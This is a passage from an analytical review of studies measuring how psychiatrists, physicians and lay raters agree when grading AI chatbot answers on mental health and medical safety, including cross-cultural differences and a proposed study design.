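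By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 11 psychiatrists like these would raise the reliability of the pooled ratings from 0.269, the ICC for one rater, to 0.80. On boundaries it would take about 42. A typical scale would probably take more than 11, because the pooled ICC treats the ratings on all eight scales as one set and is likely higher because the psychiatrists agreed that the responses did better on some scales than on others. The eight separate ICCs average only 0.21, and at that level it would take about 15 raters to reach 0.80.

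The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to people with hallucinations, where the average distance from the mean was 0.602, and about responses to suicidal thoughts, at 0.598. They disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.461. (The abstract lists suicide and self-harm first, but hallucinations are slightly ahead in the paper's table.) Jafari and colleagues report that the difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares one of the highest categories with the lowest, out of 45 possible pairs. The ten most disputed responses are stronger evidence, because seven of them concern suicide or self-harm, although those two topics make up only a fifth of the set.

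Agreement also depended on which model wrote the response. On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's responses, with an average distance of 0.921. On all scales together, they disagreed slightly more about Grok-4's. A developer can't assume that raters who agree about one chatbot will agree as much about another.

### Who saw the most harm?

The paper is inconsistent about whether high scores on its two harm scales mean more harm or less. In the methods section, 1 is the worst score and 5 the best on every scale. In the appendix, likewise, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. But in the results section, higher scores indicate more potential harm. That section concludes that psychiatrist C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the responses as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did.

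The appendix is almost certainly right about the direction of the scales. The psychiatrists saw its wording on screen next to each response. If C had used the scales the other way round, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would mean nearly every response was likely to lead to death or serious harm, which is hard to believe of these models. C also told the interviewers that the harm was often "a missed opportunity" to direct someone to help. That is much closer to the appendix's description of a 4, which mentions minor omissions.

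C saw the least danger in the responses, and B saw the most. C's average was 4.76 on the two harm scales and 3.27 on the other six, which suggests that C found the responses safe but not very good. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer could hurt someone would find C the most lenient of the three, but one who also requires a safe answer to make clear what the chatbot is would find C by far the strictest. Combining all eight scales hides much of this, because C's generous harm scores offset the low marks elsewhere. C's overall average is 0.55 points below A's, but the gap is 0.87 on the six scales that don't measure harm.

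### Three ideas of a good answer

After the psychiatrists rated the responses, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes and found three orientations. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and tended to pass responses that avoided harm even if they offered limited help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a correct but cold reply a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and stage of development, and thought a chatbot should tell users plainly what it is because it can't determine how isolated they are or whom they can turn to.

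A might like the answer to the 19-year-old because it is warm and gives her a crisis line. B would want to know whether she was likely to call. C would object that the answer never says it comes from an AI, and perhaps also that it sends her to her family without knowing anything about them.

These accounts are plausible, but only one person holds each orientation, so we can't separate it from their specialty, experience or temperament. The researchers also searched the interviews for explanations of gaps they had already found in the ratings, and people can usually give coherent reasons for a judgment after making it. The best evidence for a settled standard is on boundaries, where C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Ratings that uniform look much more like the result of applying a rule than of carelessness.

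Some of the other evidence has simpler explanations. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, and Jafari and colleagues infer that the three had different ideas of how the scales relate. But C's boundaries scores varied too little to correlate much with anything, and B may have formed one general impression and used it for both scales. The raters probably did something similar with the severity and likelihood of harm, whose scores had a correlation of 0.91 across the raters.

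The wording of the boundaries scale also made disagreement more likely. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". Many chatbot answers recommend professional care and don't overstep, but never say what the chatbot is, so no point on the scale describes them. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. A seems to have based the score on the referral, and C on the missing disclaimer. C's reading is closer to the text, since a 4 requires a role statement. If the rubric had included separate items for the disclaimer and the referral, the two psychiatrists might well have agreed on both.

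### What divides the physicians on HealthBench?

In HealthBench, physicians mark whether a response meets a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. Exactly two physicians marked 94% of the response-criterion pairs, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairs.

Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so agreement on 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report this kappa, which is calculated here from the published rates.

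Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain very little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variance in the marks but only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so knowing the criterion doesn't help much to predict a split. By a rough calculation from the split rate, disagreement of all kinds makes up about 60% of the variance in the marks.

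Physicians seem to be strict about different things, since a physician-by-criterion term accounts for half of the variance otherwise attributed to the criterion and leaves the remaining 81.8% of the variance unchanged. Those who are strict about the same things might have something in common, such as a specialty, a medical school or a country, but the dataset identifies physicians only by an anonymous code. Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded and found that physicians were no more or less likely to disagree on cases in their own field, but they call this test underpowered. The dataset also has an average of only about ten marks for each combination of physician and criterion.

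Missing information made a bigger difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved. The split rate was 28.0% where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

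Psychiatrist B in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave one reason why missing context matters. B had to imagine who would receive each response, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." One physician may picture the 19-year-old with supportive parents, and another may picture her with parents who would beat her. Genuine medical uncertainty could cause less disagreement because physicians can agree that a good response admits it. Consistent with this, the criteria about hedging had the lowest split rate of any group, at 19.2%.

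However, nobody supplied the missing information and asked the physicians to grade the cases again, so we don't know whether this would have reduced their disagreement. Criteria about whether the chatbot sought more context had the highest split rate, at 30.0%. Physicians presumably applied these criteria mostly to conversations that lacked context, so the criteria, rather than the missing information, may have caused the disagreement. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

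We also can't learn much from the medical ambiguity result about how physicians' standards of good care differ, because the labels record only whether the medical facts are uncertain. Two physicians could agree completely about the 19-year-old's symptoms and risk and still disagree about whether to involve her parents.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried many other ways to predict disagreement, with little success. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their split rates after correction for multiple comparisons. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the language of the criterion and the length of the response together explained about 1% of the variation. A model that used numerical representations of each case's full text did no better than chance.

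### General advice and specific criteria

Zheng and colleagues compared how two separate groups of physicians in China graded AI responses. One group had 90 members, most of them residents, and the other had 45, nearly all more senior. Both groups faced the same 82,500 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages one score for how well the groups match on criteria met and another for how well they match on criteria not met. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.77, with a range of 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the responses.

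The two groups marked 51% and 54% of the criteria as met. Because these marks are split almost evenly between met and unmet, a macro-F1 of 0.77 corresponds to about 77% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. Both figures are calculated, since Zheng and colleagues don't report kappa.

Physicians can disagree even when the grading criteria are detailed. In one example, a patient with long-standing diabetes reports dizziness, chest tightness and near-fainting, with a blood pressure of 160/98. Agreement between the groups (macro-F1) was 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's response but 0.25 on Claude Opus 4.6's, which means they disagreed on about 20 or more of the 30 criteria for Claude's response. Claude's advice was broadly right, but many criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care or a warning not to adjust medication without a doctor. Physicians differed on whether general advice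 was enough to meet them.

Psychiatrists A and C disagreed in much the same way about whether a referral to professional help implies that the chatbot isn't a professional. With a yes-or-no criterion, raters don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4, but they still have to decide how explicit a response must be.

### Suicide conversations at one company

Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement on the same subject where Jafari and colleagues found some of the worst. Their six clinicians were two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, all with at least eight years of experience. For each of the 90 simulated conversations, one psychologist and two of the others filled in a form with 30 items, each with a definition or guidance. Their answers determined the chatbot's rating on five dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha across all the ratings was 0.77, with a confidence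 interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

Comparing the clinicians two at a time gives three pairs of ratings for each dimension of each conversation, or 1,350 pairs in total. The ratings differed in 229 pairs, so raw agreement was 83%. In 63 of those 229 pairs, one rating was "best practice" and the other was "high potential for harm". This happens partly because a different answer to a single item can move a dimension from the best category to the worst.

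Clinicians disagreed most often, 34% of the time, on whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. Under the rubric, a chatbot has high potential for harm unless it encourages the user both to get professional help and to turn to a trusted person, a rule that clinicians might dispute. An answer that gave the 19-year-old a crisis number but left out her parents would fail unless it suggested another person she could trust.

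### OpenAI's clinicians and a study of psychosis

OpenAI's agreement figure of 71% to 77% comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who judged whether more than 1,800 responses to conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI were desirable. OpenAI doesn't report what share they considered desirable, so we can't work out kappa. If it was half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If it was 80%, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which means a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 on Landis and Koch's scale, but it doesn't say which scale it used. It also doesn't break the agreement figure down by country.

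The highest figure comes from raters who were not clinicians. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusions or hallucinations in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They consulted five psychologists and psychiatrists, drew up seven yes-or-no criteria and refined the ones on which raters agreed poorly in a trial. Two people without clinical training then marked 64 responses on all seven criteria, with a kappa of 0.80. This doesn't measure how far clinicians agree, but it suggests that people without clinical training can apply clear criteria consistently, though these two seem to have been involved in the project already.

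### Why do the figures differ so much?

The table compares the main results. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published numbers.

| Study | Raters | Type of judgment | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 US-trained psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | 32–38% | ICC 0.27, alpha 0.15 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 HealthBench physicians | Criterion met or not | 77.5% | Kappa 0.36* |
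| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Response desirable or not | 71–77% | Unknown |
| Zheng and colleagues | 135 physicians in China | Criterion met or not | 77%* | Kappa 0.54* |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians at one company | Four categories on five dimensions | 83%* | Alpha 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Criterion met or not | Not reported | Kappa 0.80 |

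The HealthBench physicians and the physicians in China had about the same raw agreement, but kappa was 0.36 for the first group and 0.54 for the second. The difference comes from base rates, because the HealthBench physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and the physicians in China marked about half. Zheng and colleagues had dropped the cases on which earlier models scored above 50%, which probably lowered the pass rate in China. The difference in kappa is therefore not evidence that physicians who share a country agree more often.

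The same effect explains much of the gap in kappa between HealthBench and VERA-MH. The clinicians at Spring Health spread their ratings over four categories, so they would agree by chance only 28% of the time, compared with 65% on HealthBench. If they had agreed 83% of the time on pass-or-fail marks with HealthBench's pass rate, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.77. The higher kappa is partly deserved, though, because agreeing on one of four categories is harder than agreeing on one of two.

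For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies had 75% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. Raw agreement of 71% to 83% on chatbot answers is not unusual for medicine.

Broad scales are a more likely reason for the psychiatrists' poor agreement in the study by Jafari and colleagues, which base rates can't explain. Each of the eight scales combines several qualities. The empathy scale, for instance, also covers open-mindedness and the absence of stigma, so two raters can attend to different parts of it. The form that Bentley and colleagues used breaks such judgments into separate items. Still, concrete criteria don't guarantee agreement. HealthBench's physicians also answered yes-or-no questions, and the criterion they were marking made little difference to how often they disagreed.

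The choice of raters also affects how much they agree. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, which made disagreement more likely. The clinicians at Spring Health all followed the same procedures and risk management rules, and Bentley and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their agreement. We can't tell from either study how much a random sample of clinicians would agree.

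Some of the spread in agreement scores comes from the choice of statistic. The psychiatrists' pooled ratings have an ICC of 0.27 but an alpha of 0.15. That difference of 0.12, from the same data, is two thirds of the gap between HealthBench's kappa and the one in China.

### Would more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration could have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreement. They argue from the interviews that the psychiatrists understood the task but had different clinical philosophies. They also worry that raters who talk for long enough will conform to one another without changing their minds, and they question whether a correct answer exists. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they acknowledge that refining the calibration might reduce some of the differences.

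If the claim is about marks, the VERA-MH result counts against it, because it shows that experienced clinicians can rate chatbots' handling of suicide risk consistently when they have training and a detailed form. The two studies also differed in their raters, conversations and scales, so the comparison is not a clean test. The feedback that Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians after every 30 conversations is unlikely to explain the consistency, since alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30, before any feedback, and was 0.77 over all 90. The earlier training, the form and the shared employer could each have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would need to give the same psychiatrists both kinds of rubric and vary the amount of training.

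The VERA-MH result doesn't contradict the claim if the claim is about what clinicians believe. The VERA-MH rubric settles the dispute over disclaimers with a rule that a chatbot that never mentions being an AI is suboptimal but has low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both apply this rule and give the same mark. C might still think the rule is far too lenient, but the agreement statistics would no longer reflect that opinion.

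When grading rules are fixed in advance, the disagreement shifts to the people who write them. Two teams can both consult clinicians and still write opposite rules. OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The response includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests grounding exercises, recommends talking to a professional or a trusted person, and asks what feels most frightening. Under Reese and colleagues' criteria, a response should suggest professional help, but it should not challenge the delusion, give other advice or encourage the user to continue the conversation. OpenAI's example would fail on those last three points. Even if the raters within each team agreed perfectly, the two teams would still train chatbots to behave differently.

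*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement directly, though for clinical notes rather than safety. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 patient encounters, and an LLM grader used both rubrics to score the same ten AI-written notes. In the later experiments, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.38 to 0.43. Leaving ties aside, the two rubrics put a given pair of notes in the same order about 70% of the time. The grader gave nearly identical scores when it repeated its work, so most of the difference must come from the clinicians' choice of criteria and weights. The notes in those experiments were mostly good, which left little difference to rank and probably lowered the correlation. All six studies in the table had every clinician use the same rubric, so they couldn't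 detect this kind of disagreement.

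## Do safety ratings differ by country and culture?

Lay raters from different parts of the world differ in what they call unsafe. The difference in overall strictness is small, but the gap on particular items can be wide. It is unknown whether clinicians differ in the same way when they grade AI answers. A limited search of papers in English found no study that compared how clinicians from different countries graded the same answers.

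### Eight datasets of lay ratings

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and demographics such as age and gender. They followed citations from well-known datasets and searched the papers of the main AI conferences. Of the 1,062 candidates they found, only eight datasets qualified.

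Three of the eight are especially important. In DICES-990 (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023), people in the US and India rated 990 chatbot conversations. Each conversation got about 52 ratings, enough to show how each country's raters split on it. In D3CODE (Davani and colleagues, 2024), more than 4,000 raters from at least ten countries judged whether short texts were offensive. It is the only one of the eight that balances ages and genders within each cultural group. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,300 raters from many countries, but they rated only their own conversations with chatbots, so no two people rated the same one.

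Of the other five, two cover AI-generated images (DIVE and CulturalFrames) and two cover hateful or toxic posts (NLPositionality and CREHate). In the fifth, from 2021, Jiang and colleagues asked people in eight countries about the severity of 66 kinds of harmful content. None of the five focuses on medical advice.

### Separating culture from age, gender and personal strictness

Saakyan and colleagues used cultural zones as a stand-in for culture. A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. The zones don't follow geography closely. For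 example, the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

The researchers then fitted a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters, items and groups together. In notation close to that used above for the ICC, it is:

$$y_{ri} = \mu + \beta_C \cdot C_r + \beta_D \cdot D_r + u_r + v_i + e_{ri}$$

Here $y_{ri}$ is the rating that rater $r$ gives item $i$, and $\mu$ is the baseline rating. $C_r$ records the rater's cultural zone, and $D_r$ records age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. $u_r$ is the rater's individual strictness that $C_r$ and $D_r$ don't explain, $v_i$ is how unsafe the item seems to raters in general, and $e_{ri}$ is the remainder. For yes-or-no ratings, the same terms predict the odds of a "yes".

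To measure what culture adds, the researchers fitted the model first with demographics, then with both demographics and zones. If the variance of $u_r$ falls from 1.00 to 0.95, for example, the zones explain 5% of the differences in strictness that demographics left unexplained. A statistical test checks whether adding the zones improved the fit by more than chance would.

| Dataset | Did raters from different countries judge the same items? | Rater variance that zones explain beyond demographics |
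|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Yes | 4.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | No | 1.1% |
| CulturalFrames | No | 18.5% |
| NLPositionality | Partly, but 97% of raters came from one zone | 2.1%, not significant |
| DIVE | Partly, without balancing by culture | None |

Zones on their own reduced the variance between raters by 5.1% on average, about as much as demographics did (5.2%). Adding zones to demographics reduced it by a further 4.6%, so most of what zones explain is not explained by age, gender or ethnicity. The improvement was significant in six of the eight datasets.

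CulturalFrames inflates these averages. Without it, the 4.6% figure would be 2.7%. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged a different set of images, so differences between cultures may be due to the images. The four datasets with a crossed design are better evidence. Including zones improved the model's fit in all four, and zones explained between 1.1% and 6.5% of the variance.

With an effect of 5%, most of the variation in strictness is among raters from the same zone. The typical difference in strictness between two raters from the same zone is only about 2.5% smaller than between two raters picked at random. Where a rater comes from is therefore a very weak predictor of how strict they will be.

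### How a small average can hide large differences

The model can detect cultural differences only when raters in one zone are stricter overall than raters in another, because it has no term for how zones differ on particular items. Suppose raters in two zones agree on 90 of 100 items. On five of the others, 80% of raters in the first zone and 20% in the second say "unsafe", and on the last five the percentages are reversed. The zones are equally strict overall, so $\beta_C$ is zero and culture explains none of the variance between raters, even though the majority verdict on ten items depends on which zone the raters come from.

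To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the world into four quadrants along the two dimensions of values, which gave them more raters per group than the zones would. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. The score for quadrant $q$ is

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

where $H_q$ is the probability that most people in quadrant $q$ would call the item unsafe, given how its raters voted. The calculation starts by treating every possible share of objectors, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and updates on the votes. A quadrant counts only if at least three of its raters voted and, as a rule, they weren't all of one gender, age group or ethnicity. The item is culturally sensitive if $S_q$ exceeds 0.5.

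In one D3CODE text, the writer asks how many decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant called it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. $H$ is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so the score for these votes is 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or 0.98.

The share of culturally sensitive items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3CODE, but only 3.0% for the kinds of harmful content that Jiang and colleagues asked about. The estimate that about 10% of items would be wrongly labelled safe if a developer left out raters in the quadrant that objects is based on these shares. Saakyan and colleagues describe the figure in their conclusion as a share of unsafe items, but they calculated it as a share of all items with enough votes.

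DIVE has the highest share of sensitive items, although zones explained none of its rater variance beyond demographics. We would expect this if cultures differ over particular images and not in overall strictness, but chance could also produce it. Suppose the same share of people, 40%, consider an item unsafe in each of two quadrants. With five raters from each, the formula would still label the item culturally sensitive about 27% of the time. If the share were 10%, it would do so less than 2% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the 27% to 6%, and in the real data it reduces the overall share of sensitive items from about 10% to about 3%. Shuffling the raters' quadrants at random and recalculating would show how many sensitive items appear by chance.

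The score could also miss some real differences, since it excludes items on which the quadrants split two against two. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that 10% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

Differences in how people use a rating scale complicate the count further. Where a dataset used a scale on which 0 meant "completely safe", Saakyan and colleagues generally counted any higher rating as a vote for unsafe. A group that gives a 1 for the slightest doubt would therefore appear to reject far more items than a group that gives a 0. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures of how well a rater's scores track severity. The first is whether items the rater scores higher are more likely to be real violations. The second is whether the rater gives violations higher scores than acceptable items. The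 researchers define violations using either the verdicts of trained raters who follow guidelines or the scores of the other lay raters. Someone who uses only the two ends of the scale may separate safe from unsafe well but can't express degrees. Measures like these help show whether two groups disagree about the items or only use the numbers differently.

Calling the items "wrongly" labelled safe also assumes that one quadrant's objection should be enough to make something unsafe. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant said a post cheering on Uganda's fight against homosexuality was harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant. Many people would want to act on that objection but not on the objection to criticism of the Catholic Church. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could make chatbots refuse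 too much.

### Can language models replace raters from other cultures?

Recruiting people in many countries is expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to predict their ratings instead. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on part of the data, and prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as raters from each quadrant. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missing unsafe items and flagging safe ones.

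On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat that rule. They matched or did worse than it for the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. The eight datasets also represent these two kinds of culture least. All four models are small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

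The researchers are more optimistic about using models to choose which items to send to a diverse group of people. After training on D3CODE, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 at telling culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe. This is a small improvement over labelling every item sensitive, which would have scored 0.67 because the two kinds of item were equally common in the test.

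Language models have also failed to reproduce the views of medical professionals. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 170 professionals whether an AI should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture associated with the language. In the US, 57% favoured adapting, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The difference between the US and Germany was statistically significant. The researchers then asked 11 language models the same question, telling each to answer as a medical professional from one of the three countries. The models favoured giving the same answer in every language 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the professionals, and their responses barely changed with the country.

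An LLM grader's scores can also be closer to the experts' scores in one country than in another. In *HealMed* (2026), medical experts and an LLM scored the same answers on five-point scales. For Thai answers, their average scores differed by at most 0.13 points on any criterion. For Chinese answers, the LLM scored safety 0.49 points lower than the experts did, and for Japanese answers it scored clinical appropriateness 0.76 points lower. These larger gaps could come from the LLM, or from Chinese and Japanese experts scoring more generously than Thai ones. Either way, replacing the experts with this grader would change how scores compare across languages.

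### What is known about clinicians?

Clinicians' shared medical education might narrow the cultural differences found in lay raters, but national professional rules might create new ones. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench marks to which physician gave them. If culture explained 5% of the differences in strictness among these physicians, it would account for only about 0.1% of the variance in marks. A study of clinicians would therefore need to examine their reactions to particular answers as well as their average scores.

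The closest study is Brooks, Blankson and colleagues' *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026). They recruited 52 physicians, including 25 in North America, 13 in Africa and eight in Asia. Each physician saw three questions from an online medical forum and ranked three answers to each, one by GPT-4, one by Meta AI and one by a physician on the forum. On average, GPT-4's answers ranked 1.55 in North America, 1.59 in Africa and 1.91 in Asia, where 1 is best. The forum physicians' answers ranked last in every region.

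This suggests only that physicians in different regions broadly agree that these AI answers are better than forum replies. The physicians ranked the answers by preference, considering accuracy and responsiveness, and did not rate their safety. Each physician received a random selection of questions, so the gap between Asia and North America may partly reflect different questions. The researchers didn't test the regional differences statistically because the groups were too small. Europe had a single respondent, and the abstract and the results section report different averages for that person.

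Other studies used clinicians from several countries but did not set out to compare their ratings by country. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM 2, drew its raters from a pool of 15 physicians from the US, the UK and India. Three raters judged each answer to 140 consumer health questions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.8 on ten of 12 aspects of quality and above 0.6 on the other two. If the three often came from different countries, agreement this high is evidence against large national differences, at least for ordinary health questions. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) used 11 physicians from the same three countries, but had no further information about their training or identity.

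In *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis*, seven surgeons from Germany, Austria and Switzerland all rated the same answers about a spinal infection. This is a crossed design, but seven raters from three neighbouring countries are too few to distinguish national differences from individual ones.

Most of the evidence from Africa and Asia comes from single-country panels. In Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rwandan clinicians rated answers to community health workers' questions on 11 five-point scales. When two raters differed by more than a point, they discussed it, and the researchers dropped the 18 questions on which the raters could not resolve the difference. This makes the scores more consistent but removes the cases most useful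 for studying disagreement. A study in Lagos, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, kept its four raters' disagreements. They agreed less on safety than on any other aspect, with a kappa of 0.50 for answers that health workers wrote with GPT's help and 0.44 for those they wrote alone.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, from Kenya, also covers 11 aspects of quality. But its raters saw different cases from the raters in Rwanda, so researchers can't use the scores to compare the two groups.

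Clinicians in one country can also disagree about what suits their own culture. Han, So and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, had ten Korean psychiatrists rate replies to 50 diary entries from users of a Korean mental health app. For cultural appropriateness, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of all ten ratings was 0.58 for a Korean model's replies and 0.21 for GPT-4o's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the ICCs for a single psychiatrist's ratings would be about 0.12 and 0.03. Each model's replies were probably similar to one another, which lowers an ICC. Even so, a developer who asked one Korean psychiatrist whether a reply suited Korean users would learn very little about what the others thought.

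There is better evidence that rubrics written for one country don't work well in another. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that only 39% of HealthBench's rubric criteria were directly applicable in Japan. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese physicians revised the rubrics for 79 HealthBench conversations, and an LLM grader marked the same answers with the revised rubrics and with plain translations. On the criteria that had changed, 17.7% of the marks flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply repeated its work. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar (Kendall's tau of 0.82), so a stable ranking can hide many changes to individual marks.

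Much of this revision concerned local facts that affect what is safe or useful for the user, such as emergency numbers, insurance and available drugs. An American physician would presumably accept most of these changes after learning the relevant facts about Japan. The study therefore shows that rubrics need to reflect local facts, but it doesn't show that Japanese and American physicians have different standards of good care.

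### Why 60 countries are not enough

OpenAI's pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries brings more backgrounds into the grading, but it does not necessarily show how national differences affect the grades.

A researcher can test whether country matters by comparing how often two clinicians from the same country agree with how often two from different countries do. Suppose each of the 60 countries supplied five clinicians, and two clinicians chosen at random graded each response. The two would come from the same country only 1.3% of the time, or for about 24 of 1,800 responses, which is roughly the number that OpenAI's psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed. Only a very large difference in agreement would show up in so few pairs.

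To test whether safety ratings differ by country, the researcher also needs a record of each clinician's country, which HealthBench's public data lacks. Even with that record, clinicians from different countries have to grade the same conversations, because otherwise a difference in ratings could come from the conversations rather than the raters. Recruiting many clinicians from each of a few countries would work better than recruiting a handful from each of 60.

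### The study that would answer the question

A reasonable design would recruit 20 clinicians in each of six countries. Half of each group would be psychiatrists and half psychologists, so that a difference between professions doesn't look like one between countries. The clinicians should come from several employers, and the researchers should record where each person grew up, trained and now works. At least two of the countries should belong to the same cultural zone, to help show whether any difference comes from culture or something else, such as the health system.

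All 120 clinicians would grade the same 200 responses to messages like the 19-year-old's, using the same rubric. The responses should range from good to dangerous. Each message should state where the user lives and what help is available there, so that clinicians don't disagree just because they imagine different circumstances. Each clinician should grade 20 of the responses again a few weeks later, to show how much of the disagreement persists.

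The analysis needs the term that the model for lay raters lacks:

$$y_{ri} = \mu + a_c + v_i + b_{ci} + u_r + e_{ri}$$

Here $c$ is the country of clinician $r$, $a_c$ is how strict that country's clinicians are in general, and $b_{ci}$ is their shared reaction to response $i$. If only $a_c$ varies between countries, clinicians in some countries are equally stricter about every response, and a developer could adjust for that. If $b_{ci}$ varies too, clinicians in different countries favour different responses, and adjusting for strictness would not remove that disagreement.

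Twenty clinicians per country are enough to estimate how much $b_{ci}$ varies across 200 responses, but too few to estimate its value precisely for any one response. If 70% of clinicians in one country and 40% in another pass a response, the standard error of that 30-point gap is 15 points, so the gap is barely significant. With 200 responses and 15 pairs of countries, many gaps of that size would appear by chance. The researchers should test whether $b_{ci}$ varies at all before they interpret individual responses.

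The first round would produce 24,000 gradings and the repeats another 2,400. At $9.17 per assessment, the rate Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors in Rwanda, the total would be about $242,000. Clinicians in richer countries would cost more.

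## What has psychiatry learned about clinicians from different countries?

Since the 1960s, psychiatrists have asked colleagues from different countries to judge the same patients. They found national differences much larger than those among lay raters of AI safety, and shared interviews and diagnostic criteria later reduced some of them. Most of this research concerns diagnosis, which is a different task from grading a chatbot's answer. The results therefore show how far clinicians from different countries can diverge, but they don't measure disagreement about AI responses.

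### The US-UK Diagnostic Project

In the 1950s, American mental hospitals recorded far more schizophrenia and far less manic-depressive illness among new patients than English hospitals did. The US-UK Diagnostic Project began in 1965 to find out whether the patients differed or the psychiatrists used these terms differently.

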